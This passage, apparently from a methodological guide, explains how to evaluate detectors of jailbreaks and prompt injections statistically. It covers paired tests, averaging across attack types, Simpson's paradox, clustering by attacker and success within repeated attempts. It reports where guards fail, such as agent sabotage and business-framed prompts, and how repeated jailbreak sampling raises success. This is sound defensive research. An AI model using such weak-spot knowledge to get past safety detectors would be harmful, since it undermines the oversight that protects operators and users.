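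More harmless runs help only if they resemble real traffic. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) tested five commercial and open detectors on rephrased versions of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged 5–92% of the rephrased versions. A conformal method that adjusts the threshold to each prompt narrowed this range to 11–23%, but it also lowered the detection rate on a standard set of jailbreaks from 36–100% to 10–42%.

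### Two detectors on the same attacks

Suppose a second detector catches 180 of the 200 invented attacks, against 170 for the first. Because both detectors faced the same attacks, the testers can compare their results attack by attack. If the detectors had faced different attacks, the textbook 95% interval for the five-point difference would run from −1.5 to 11.5 points, and the second detector might be no better.

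| | Second detector catches | Second detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| **First detector catches** | 166 | 4 |
| **First detector misses** | 14 | 16 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 18 attacks on which the detectors disagree, because the other 182 don't show which is better. If the detectors were equally good, each of the 18 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 4, in either direction, would be 0.031. This is fairly good evidence that the second detector is better, although the same totals looked inconclusive before.

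The total catches alone don't show whether the difference between two detectors could be due to chance. If the second detector had caught 25 attacks that the first missed, and missed 15 that the first caught, it would still have 180 catches, but the p-value would be 0.15. A report that compares two detectors should therefore include how many attacks each one caught that the other missed. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which compares language models that look for faults in agent runs, applies the exact McNemar test to its results for individual types of fault.

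The exact test is slightly too cautious. Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction and gives 0.019 here. For the size of the difference he recommends an interval by Bonett and Price. It adds 1 to each disagreement count and 2 to the number of attacks, then applies the textbook formula for paired data. With *b* = 15/202 and *c* = 5/202, the interval is

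(*b* − *c*) ± 1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / 202)

which runs from 0.7 to 9.2 points in favour of the second detector.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results because every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below 95% in small tests. In Arawjo's later simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than that Bayesian method and ran much faster. He also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases, so Bonett-Price is the better choice for the 200 attacks here.

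## Results by attack type and the trouble with averages

The invented detector catches 85% of attacks overall, but its detection rate varies widely across the four attack types. It catches 95% of data thefts, 90% of destructive actions, 60% of credential misuse and 30% of sabotage. Two common ways of combining these rates give results 16 points apart.

The *pooled average*, or micro-average, divides all detections by all events, which gives 170 / 200, or 85%. The *average of group rates*, or macro-average, is the mean of the four rates, however many runs each one rests on:

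(95% + 90% + 60% + 30%) / 4 = 69%

The pooled average weights each attack type by its number of runs, so data theft gets half the total weight and sabotage a twentieth. The average of group rates weights all four types equally. Catching one more sabotage run would raise the pooled average by 0.5 percentage points and the average of group rates by 2.5.

These weights amount to an assumption about how common each attack is. A different assumption gives a different detection rate for the same detector.

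| Assumed mix | Data theft | Destructive action | Credential misuse | Sabotage | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test (pooled average) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 85% |
| Equal shares (average of group rates) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 69% |
| Mostly credential misuse | 5% | 5% | 70% | 20% | 57% |

The pooled average estimates the share of attacks the detector would catch if attack types occurred in the same proportions as in the test. That helps an operator only if real attackers choose attack types in those proportions, and testers may have written more of the attacks that were easy to write. The average of the rates for each attack type shows how the detector does on a typical type. It equals the share of attacks caught if all types are equally common, but that assumption is no better supported than the test's proportions. An operator with records of real attacks can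 weight the rates by the proportions in those records instead, although attackers who learn that sabotage works will try it more often.

The ranking of two detectors can depend on the choice of average. A detector that catches 80% of every attack type would score lower than the invented detector on the pooled average (80% against 85%) but higher on the average of group rates (80% against 69%).

Published evaluations of guard models average their results differently. *RealGuard* (2026) weights its F1 scores by the number of samples in each test set, while *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives each of seven content categories equal weight. HiveTrace's leaderboard of guard models uses harmonic and geometric means so that a weak group lowers the score more. For the four invented rates, the geometric mean is 63% and the harmonic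 mean is 56%. Both means penalise a detector with uneven results, but neither is the share of attacks it would catch under a mix chosen in advance.

A single case can also greatly change an average of group rates. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence for AI systems that connect to outside tools, using 3,479 attacks in five categories. If a referral to a human reviewer counts as a catch, the defence caught between 92.8% and 98.1% of attacks in four categories and missed the only attack in the fifth. The pooled rate across all attacks is 94.8%. The average of the five category rates is 76.9%, but it rises to 96.1% if the category with one attack is left out.

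### The spread behind published headline rates

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%, and flagged 82.0% of the harmful prompts. But 800 of the 935 harmful prompts came from public collections. On 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, nearly all of them harmful, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 33.8%, and it ranked fifth of the nine guards listed.

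The results by category, with the guards combined, show how much a single figure leaves out.

| Attack category | Prompts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from JailbreakBench | 100 | 72–91%, depending on the subcategory |
| Public collection of jailbreak techniques | 299 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 43% |
| New: framed as research | 47 | 23% |
| New: social engineering | 10 | 16% |
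| New: several steps | 10 | 16% |
| New: edge of policy | 10 | 11% |
| New: framed as company business | 28 | 3% |

Even the 3% is an average that combines very different results from individual guards. The percentages fit nine guards, not ten, so the business category had 252 attempts (28 × 9) and eight detections. LlamaGuard-3-1B made seven of those detections, catching 25% of the 28 prompts, and the other eight guards made one in total.

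LlamaGuard-3-1B also had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, at 51.0%. But it flagged 36% of the harmless prompts in the full test, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more prompts of all kinds. A table of detection rates by attack type should therefore include each classifier's false-alarm rate.

The size of the drop in accuracy between public and new prompts is a poor way to choose a detector, although Young proposes ranking guards mainly by how small it is. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks best by this measure because its accuracy falls only from 56.2% to 49.7%. A guard that flips a coin would rank even higher, since its expected drop is zero.

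*HazardAuditor* (2026) reports a similar spread within one test. Its guard caught 81.28% of 3,200 unsafe requests to computer-using agents, but the rate was 96.54% for malicious code, 69.22% for sensitive information and 42.95% for resource abuse. An operator worried about agents using up a computing budget would learn little from the overall rate.

Attack type doesn't always matter this much. *PIDS-Bench* split 1,097 prompt injections into six subtypes, and its two detectors caught between 95.8% and 100% of each subtype. The paper concludes that these detectors' main weaknesses lie elsewhere. A breakdown like this is still worth publishing, because without it readers can't know that the rates are similar.

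### A detector that wins on every type and loses overall

Suppose another company tests a rival detector on 200 attacks of its own, with more of the difficult types.

| | Invented detector | Rival detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 95 / 100 = 95% | 29 / 30 = 97% |
| Destructive action | 54 / 60 = 90% | 28 / 30 = 93% |
| Credential misuse | 18 / 30 = 60% | 49 / 70 = 70% |
| Sabotage | 3 / 10 = 30% | 28 / 70 = 40% |
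| **All attacks** | **170 / 200 = 85%** | **134 / 200 = 67%** |

The rival has the higher rate on every type, but its pooled average is 18 points lower because credential misuse and sabotage made up 70% of the attacks in its test and 20% of those in the invented detector's. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses a familiar version as a test question for language models. In it, one university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall, but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants.

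The reversal can't happen when both detectors are tested on the same attacks, because each attack type then has the same weight in both averages. It becomes possible again if the testers drop some cases for only one detector. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) removed an attack category from a public test because its guard model had seen that material in training. The guard had caught 99.6% of that category, so removing it lowered the overall detection rate from 80.6% to 78.4%. The paper warns that it did not rescore competing guards this way, so their published results and the 78.4% come from different mixes of attacks.

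A total can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. The overall results showed no such effect, but separating ambiguous situations from clear ones showed that bias in the ambiguous ones had become significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

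Splitting the results is right only if the detector can't influence which group a run falls into. In a medical example from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group. The age groups give the right answer because a drug can't change a patient's age. Grouping by attack type works for the same reason, since an attacker usually decides on data theft before the detector sees anything. Grouping by the amount of data stolen would be misleading, because a good detector stops many thefts while they are still small, so the "large theft" group would consist mostly of the detector's failures.

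### One mix for both detectors

*Standardisation* removes the reversal by applying the same mix to both detectors. If *D*₁ to *D*ₖ are a detector's rates on *k* types and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the chosen shares, which add up to 1, then

standardised detection rate = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*D*ₖ

The rival's test consisted of 15% data theft, 15% destructive action, 35% credential misuse and 35% sabotage. With that mix, the invented detector's rate becomes

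0.15 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.35 × 30% = 59%

The rival now leads by 67% to 59%. It also leads with the invented detector's mix, by 89% to 85%, and with equal shares, by 75% to 69%. It leads under every mix because it has the higher rate on every attack type. When each detector is better on some types, the mix can determine which one scores higher, so testers should choose the mix before they see the results.

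Standardisation makes the comparison fair, but it can also make it less precise. The standard error is

√(*w*₁²*D*₁(1 − *D*₁)/*n*₁ + … + *w*ₖ²*D*ₖ(1 − *D*ₖ)/*n*ₖ)

where *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the numbers of runs. For the 59% this comes to 6.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the original 85%, because ten sabotage runs now carry 35% of the weight. The textbook 95% interval for the rival's eight-point lead runs from about −5 to 21 points. So the 18-point deficit was an artefact of the mix, but these tests are too small to establish that the rival is better.

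The same caution applies to successive versions of a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often AI systems give unsafe answers when a jailbreak disguises the request. The increase averaged 7.57 percentage points over eight systems, compared with 19.8 in version 0.5, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the lower figure as an improvement in safety. The average depends on the mix of systems, since the three smaller ones in version 1.0 averaged about 21 points and the five large ones must therefore have averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues also changed the prompts, the attacks and the automated evaluator, and reweighting the systems cannot correct for those changes.

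### What ten sabotage runs can show

The detector caught 3 of 10 sabotage attacks, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. If its true detection rate for sabotage were 85%, it would catch three or fewer of ten attacks about once in 7,400 tests. The weakness is therefore almost certainly real, but ten runs are too few to tell whether the detector catches an eighth of sabotage attacks or more than half. Estimating the rate to within ten points would take about 80 sabotage runs.

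Perfect scores on small groups are just as uncertain. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a detector on 30 attacks hidden in business documents, six from each of five families. The detector caught 22 of the 30, with all six caught in three families, three in another and one in the last. The Wilson interval for six out of six is 61% to 100%, so a family with a perfect score could still have a true detection rate below 70%. The interval for one out of six is 3% to 56%. The paper originally reported an F1 of 1.000, and it acknowledges that this figure did not reflect the uneven performance across families.

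*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a small detector for assistants that look up documents before they answer. The detector reads the user's question together with the retrieved text and labels the pair "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious-instruction". Its recall on 311 malicious records was 0.994, with a Wilson interval of 0.977 to 0.998. On the smallest class, "suspicious", it got 1 of 6 right, with an interval of 0.030 to 0.564. It labeled 97.4% of all 659 records correctly, but its average recall across the three classes was only 71%.

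Here, the average of class rates makes the detector look worse than it is. "Suspicious" is a label for borderline text, not a type of attack. The detector mislabeled five of the six suspicious records, but it called four of those five malicious. If either label raises an alarm, it flagged five of the six. Rai concludes that six records are too few to support a strong claim either way.

### Partial pooling

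Between trusting each small group's own rate and giving every type the same overall rate, there is a compromise called *partial pooling*. It assumes that the types' true rates come from one shared distribution, and it pulls each measured rate towards the centre of that distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes this as "borrowing strength" from related groups. In the usual version, the beta-binomial model, the estimate for a type with *x* detections in *n* runs is

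(*x* + *s* × *m*) / (*n* + *s*)

Here *m* is the typical rate across types and *s* is the strength of the pull. This is the same as adding *s* imaginary runs with a detection rate of *m* to each group. If *s* is 20, the estimate for a group of 100 runs moves one sixth of the way to the typical rate, while the estimate for a group of ten moves two thirds of the way. The table uses the 69% average of group rates as *m*.

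| | Runs | Measured | Weak pull, *s* = 2 | Strong pull, *s* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 100 | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Destructive action | 60 | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Credential misuse | 30 | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| Sabotage | 10 | 30% | 36% | 56% |

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends such a model for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others, because it makes the estimates for the small tasks more precise. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies the same kind of model to a single AI system with a small testing budget, and also uses it to estimate how much performance varies with the wording of the prompt.

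The method can mistakenly treat a real weakness as bad luck. With *s* = 20, the 95% interval for sabotage runs from 38% to 73%, which is narrower than the 11% to 61% from a uniform prior but excludes the 30% that the testers measured. A manager who saw only the pooled estimate would think the detector catches more than half of sabotage attacks.

Software normally estimates *s* from the data. When types have similar rates, *s* is large and the types share a lot of information. The four invented rates are so far apart that a simple estimate puts *s* at about 2, which moves the sabotage figure only to 36%. But four types are too few to determine *s* well, so the analyst's prior on *s* can strongly affect the results. The model also assumes that nothing known in advance sets one type apart. This is doubtful for sabotage, which an agent may carry out with small changes that look like ordinary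 work.

Partial pooling can turn an undecided result into a firm one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies when to end an evaluation, checked nine comparisons for a negligible effect. Six passed and three were undecided when analyzed separately, but all nine passed after partial pooling. That is reasonable if the nine comparisons are alike, but the evidence for the three undecided ones came largely from the other six.

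A report that uses partial pooling should print the raw counts beside the adjusted rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with five biology tasks, fitted models with and without pooling. If the two kinds of model give different estimates for an attack type with few runs, more runs of that type will help more than a better statistical model.

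### Deciding what counts as a type

All of these calculations depend on how the testers sorted the attacks. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 invented data thefts the agent used a stolen password, and that the detector caught 16 of those 20. If the testers filed these runs under credential misuse instead, the rate for data theft would rise from 95% to 79 / 80, or 99%, and the rate for credential misuse would rise from 60% to 34 / 50, or 68%. Both rates would rise because the detector did worse on the moved runs than on other thefts but better than on other credential misuse. The average of group rates would go from 69% to 72%, although the detector caught the same attacks. Testers can avoid this by writing a rule for overlapping cases before they score anything, such as filing each run under the harm rather than the method.

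Harm and method can also be separate labels. Maple and colleagues classify each jailbreak prompt by the hazard it could lead to, such as violent crime, and by the mechanism it uses, such as role play. This avoids having to choose between the two, but the number of prompts in each combination quickly becomes small, since eleven hazards and eleven mechanisms make 121 combinations.

Some published categories have no usable definition. The 3,479 attacks on the tool-connection defence had labels inherited from other collections, and the data include no explanation of how a "semantic attack" differs from a "prompt injection". A finer list has 31 attack types, but two of them cover 3,393 attacks, fifteen contain one attack each, and one concept appears under two spellings. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* acknowledges these problems and concludes that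 the finer list can't support estimates.

How the testers made the attacks mattered more than these labels. They placed many texts inside fixed templates, and the malicious templates themselves contained suspicious phrases. The defence caught 86.2% of the original attacks, 97.0% of those labelled "transformed" and 99.9% of those labelled "synthetic". The overall 94.8% therefore depends on how often the testers added templates. A rule that looked only for the four malicious templates would have caught 72.8% of the attacks with no false alarms.

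Dividing results by features unrelated to the attacker's aim is also useful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) grouped prompts by length and complexity and found that no family of detectors was best in every group. Some families did well on long, explicit attacks but failed on short ones that gave little context.

If testers divide the attacks into groups in enough different ways after seeing the results, the detector will look weak on some group by chance. Suppose a detector catches 85% of every kind of attack, and someone splits 200 attacks into 20 groups of ten at random. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will have a detection rate of 60% or lower. An unexpected weak group is a good reason to run new attacks of that kind, and the report should say that the testers found it by searching.

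A low rate may also reflect a disagreement about what counts as an attack. In one of Young's new prompts, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database. An honest supplier could send the same message, so a guard that lets it pass has not clearly made a mistake. In the distillation study, all five models did poorly on the same three of seven content categories, although the largest had over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The paper attributes the poor results to the category definitions because added capacity helped so little.

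When software assigns the types, it needs an option for cases that fit none of them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts reports of AI incidents into security categories. About 38% of the reports in its reference set belonged in no category, but the classifier never used "out of scope", so it assigned each of them to a category anyway. If a detector were scored on groups like these, the misplaced cases would raise or lower its score for each type.

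### Types missing from the test or from training

Every average gives a weight of zero to attack types that the test leaves out. If such types make up a share *u* of real attacks, and the detector catches a share *D* of the rest, its overall detection rate lies between

(1 − *u*) × *D* and (1 − *u*) × *D* + *u*

For the invented detector, with *D* = 85% and *u* = 10%, the range is 76.5% to 86.5%. The report should list the known omissions so that readers can choose their own *u*. Maple and colleagues, for example, report that they left attacks based on deceptive framing out of the results because their automated evaluator couldn't judge the answers reliably.

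Testers can estimate how well a detector catches unfamiliar attacks by *holding out* one type. They train the detector and set its threshold without any sabotage attacks, then measure how many sabotage attacks it catches. They repeat this for each of the other three types. The results describe the training method more than the finished detector, which will have been trained on all four types.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with whole datasets. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. The area under the ROC curve was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, where every collection contributes to both training and testing, than when training excluded the test collection. For single collections, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points. One likely reason is that collections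 have a recognisable style. A classifier trained to name the source of a prompt was right 96.6% of the time, so a detector can learn which collections are harmful instead of what makes a prompt harmful.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) found almost no loss with a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The testers held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. All four families pursue the same goal, so they may closely resemble one another. The harmless prompts used for training and testing also came from the same pool. A detector that had only learned to recognise that pool could flag everything else and get a near-perfect score. Holding out a source of harmless prompts as well would rule this out.

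Rai's detector shows how poorly a high test score can carry over to other attacks. Its training and test attacks came from the same generator and shared some templates. On 300 attacks from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark, it caught 0.7%, while the same language model had caught 14.3% before any training as a detector. PoisonedRAG attacks plant false facts in the documents and contain no instructions, so Rai argues that they are outside the detector's purpose. That fits the design, but 500 of the 5,233 records generated to train and test the detector were of a type called "poisoning", so someone choosing a detector from a list of type names would have expected it to catch these attacks.

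## Results by attacker and repeated attempts

In the invented test, the detector missed one of attacker A's 40 attacks and 18 of attacker E's. Each attacker has habits, such as a favourite trick or a way of phrasing requests. If the detector misses about half of E's first 20 attacks, it will probably miss about half of the next 20, so those add less information than 20 attacks by a new person would.

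The interval of 79% to 89% for the detection rate does not account for this. It roughly describes the detection rate to expect if the same five people attacked again, but an operator wants to know the rate for new attackers.

### The clustered standard error

A *cluster* is a set of cases that resemble one another because they share a source, in this case an attacker. Suppose *G* attackers make *m* attempts each, so that *n* = *G* × *m*, and the detection rate is *p*. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus the covariances between every two parts. Attempts by different attackers are independent, so their covariances are zero. Any two attempts by the same attacker have a correlation ρ, and each attempt has *m* − 1 others by the same person. The variance of the measured rate is therefore

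*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. It is 1 when ρ is 0, so the usual formula holds, and rises to *m* when ρ is 1, so 40 attempts by one person count as a single attempt. The *effective sample size*, *n* divided by the design effect, is the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information as the actual sample.

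Testers don't know ρ, but they can estimate the standard error from each attacker's total. At the overall rate of 85%, the classifier would catch 34 of 40 attempts.

| Attacker | Caught | Difference from 34 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | +5 | 25 |
| B | 38 | +4 | 16 |
| C | 37 | +3 | 9 |
| D | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 22 | −12 | 144 |
| **Sum** | **170** | **0** | **194** |

clustered standard error = √(*G* / (*G* − 1) × sum of squares) / *n* = √(5/4 × 194) / 200 = 7.8 points

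The usual formula gives 2.5 points. The variance is therefore 9.5 times as large as for independent attempts, and the effective sample size is 200 / 9.5, or about 21. The implied correlation between attempts by the same person is (9.5 − 1) / 39, or about 0.22. Even this modest correlation removes most of the information when each person makes 40 attempts.

If the same attackers made 400 attempts each and still differed as much, the standard error would fall only from 7.8 to 7.5 points. Spreading the original 200 attempts over 50 attackers, with four attempts each, would lower it to 3.3 points.

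Harmless runs form clusters too. Suppose the 20,000 harmless runs came from 1,000 users with 20 runs each, and all 20 false alarms came from one user with an unusual job. The standard error of the 0.1% false-alarm rate would be 0.1 points instead of 0.02.

### An upper limit above 100%

With so few attackers, the standard error is a rough estimate. The usual remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. For five attackers, the multiplier is 2.78 and the interval runs from 63% to 107%.

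The interval's upper limit of 107% is impossible, since no detector can catch more than 100% of attacks. The *t*-interval assumes that the average rate varies symmetrically around the true one, which is roughly right for hundreds of attackers but wrong for five when one of them is far below the others. Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values but would not make the lower limit more trustworthy. Most of the test's evidence about variation between attackers comes from one person, whose attacks were caught 63% of the time. If the testers had recruited only A to D, they would have reported 92.5%, with an interval from 84% to 101%, which excludes the fifth attacker's rate.

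Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, faced the same problem with classifiers of texts when each author had written several. Her remedy puts the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, after first shrinking it to allow for the small number of people:

21 × (1.96 / 2.78)² = 10.5

The Wilson interval for 85% of 10.5 cases runs from 55% to 96%. In Anglin's simulations with 5 to 50 people, intervals of this kind contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Results from the same simulated person had a correlation near 0.1, about half that for the invented attackers, so the coverage here could be somewhat different. Still, 55% to 96% better reflects the uncertainty about new attackers than 79% to 89%.

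### How large the effect is in published tests

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to tests of language models. Its clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or one maths problem in several languages. Miller's formula leaves out the factor *G* / (*G* − 1). With five attackers, it would give 7.0 points instead of 7.8, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of passages. The table shows Miller's results for Anthropic models, and the last column is calculated from them.

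| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered | Ratio | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The ratio for DROP is almost the same as in the invented test, but DROP has 588 clusters, so its standard error is reliable. No one could have predicted from the design alone that clustering would triple the error on one reading test and hardly change it on another. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which for a detector means writing "200 attacks by 5 attackers".

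Some evaluations use the number of clusters as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 670 model outputs from 52 prompts, without a stored verdict for each output, and calculated a Wilson interval as if there had been 52 cases. This method needs no extra data, but the interval is probably too wide because it treats outputs from the same prompt as identical.

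Most recent work uses a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole clusters at random with replacement and recalculates the rate each time. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), which compared conversations between five pairings of models, the cluster bootstrap's intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling single conversations. For the invented test, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 70% to 96%. About a third of the redrawn sets contain no attacks by E (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

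That interval stays below 100%, but it is too narrow. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical tasks, the 95% cluster bootstrap interval contained the true rate 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15, while a *t*-interval based on the clusters reached 93% to 95%. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which used 40 coding tasks from software repositories, coverage fell from 91% when the tasks came from eight repositories to zero when they came from one. Resampling a single cluster returns the same cluster every time, so the interval has zero width. *Cortex* (2026), a report on a system for controlling coding agents, warns that such an interval is not evidence of certainty.

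A two-level bootstrap also redraws the attempts within each attacker it has drawn. When Anglin simulated 20 people with about 30 texts each, this raised coverage from 91.7% to 94.7%. With about three texts per person, it made the intervals wider than necessary. (Both versions added an imaginary person with one success and one failure, to avoid trouble near 0% and 100%.)

A bootstrap should redraw whatever would change if the test were repeated. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) used three automated attackers, each started several times from different random seeds. Its bootstrap redrew the starts and the test questions but kept the three attackers fixed, and the paper states that its intervals hold only for those three. If the five invented attackers were likewise the only ones of interest, the standard error would be 2.3 points. That figure is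 suitable for tracking whether a new version of the detector does better against the same five people, but not for reporting the uncertainty about attackers in general.

### One attempt, one attacker, *k* attempts

"The attack success rate was 15%" can mean at least three things. The success rate *per attempt* is the share of attacks that the detector misses, which is 30 / 200, or 15%, in the invented test. The success rate *per attacker* is the share of attackers who get at least one attack past the detector, which is 100% in the same test because all five did. The success rate *within k attempts* is the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds, and it is the rate that matters when a single miss is enough to leak the customer database.

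If every attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one in ten would be

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%

But the attackers in the test have different rates. Calculating the chance from each attacker's own rate and then averaging gives (22% + 40% + 54% + 80% + 99.7%) / 5, or 59%.

| Attempts | From the pooled 15% | Attacker by attacker, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
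| 3 | 39% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 59% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 89% |

The pooled calculation is too high because it spreads some of E's successes across the other attackers, but a second success by E does not add another successful attacker. This overestimate occurs whenever attackers have different success rates and make more than one attempt each.

The last column is too low, however. For 40 attempts it gives 89%, although all five attackers did succeed within 40. The error comes from treating each measured rate as exact. When testers have recorded at least *k* attempts per attacker, they can avoid it by counting. If an attacker had *c* successes in *m* attempts, the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain at least one success is

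1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. For A, with one success in 40, the chance within ten attempts is 10 / 40, or 25%, instead of 22%. The average over the five attackers becomes 63%, and its *t*-interval runs from 25% to 100%. Anyone who quotes the 63% should quote the interval as well.

Forecasting beyond the recorded number of attempts is harder. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, repeated jailbreaks of 159 harmful requests and predicted the share that would succeed within 1,000 tries from 100 tries each. Here the groups are requests rather than attackers, but the arithmetic is the same. Using each request's own rate gave predictions that were off by 12 points on average, because a request with no success in 100 tries counts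 as impossible for ever. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution. The share of requests still unbroken then falls roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break:

success within *N* = 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n* / *N*)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% will succeed within 1,000. Extrapolating this way was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Estimating α requires many groups, so five attackers would not be enough.

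The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters succeeded less often on the first try than a program trained to write adversarial endings to prompts, but more often by 15 tries. Developers who test a detector with one attempt per attack could therefore work on the wrong threat.

### Attempts that depend on one another

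All of these calculations assume that an attacker's attempts are independent once the attacker's rate is known. But an attacker who sees an alarm rewords the request, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Attempts are also dependent when an attacker repeats an identical prompt, because a detector that always gives the same text the same score will catch it all ten times or not at all. *Cortex* handles adaptation by counting a whole sequence of adjusted attacks as one trial with a fixed budget. Similarly, the simplest way to measure success within ten attempts is to give each of many attackers ten attempts and count how many attackers succeed.

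The operator's response matters just as much. If the first alarm ends the attacker's access immediately, the attacker succeeds only if the detector misses the first attack, so the chance of at least one success is 15% however many attempts the attacker planned. If the operator waits for three alarms before ending access, the attacker fails only when the detector catches the first three attacks, and the average chance of success is 33%, as in the row for three attempts. An attacker who can open ten accounts again has a roughly 60% chance of success.

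Repeated attempts therefore favor the defender when an alarm closes the account. Every attacker in the invented test triggered at least 22 alarms, and even E had less than a 1% chance of avoiding an alarm in ten attempts. But closing accounts only helps if the alarms come in time and the attacker cannot easily return, and every false alarm locks out an innocent user. A report should state the assumed response to an alarm before giving a rate for *k* attempts.

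### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They treat a published rate as an estimate of some underlying probability, which the testers have to define with a *threat model*. Theirs has three parts:

- the criteria for what counts as a success;
- the range of goals that attackers pursue, and how common each goal is;
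- the conditions, meaning the attackers' resources, information and constraints.

The testers also need an *aggregation rule*, which turns the results of single attempts into a result for each goal. One rule counts a single attempt per goal, and another counts a goal as achieved if any of 392 attempts succeeds. Kaur similarly points out that harm rates can change with the attack procedure, the scoring or the sampling, even when the model stays the same.

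The number 392 comes from an earlier study, which reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for a rival method. The study generated 392 answers to each request for the first method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but it generated only one answer for the second. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

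Chouldechova and colleagues then tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings made the answers more random. At the predictable settings, a request tended to work nearly every time or fail nearly every time, so repeats added little. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 tries are enough to make at least one success likely even when the chance per try is small.

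They also sent 160 requests to the smaller model 50 times each, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, the best reached 88% on that model and most stayed below 60%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different judges, but an attack tested with repeated attempts should at least do better than repeating the request without a jailbreak.

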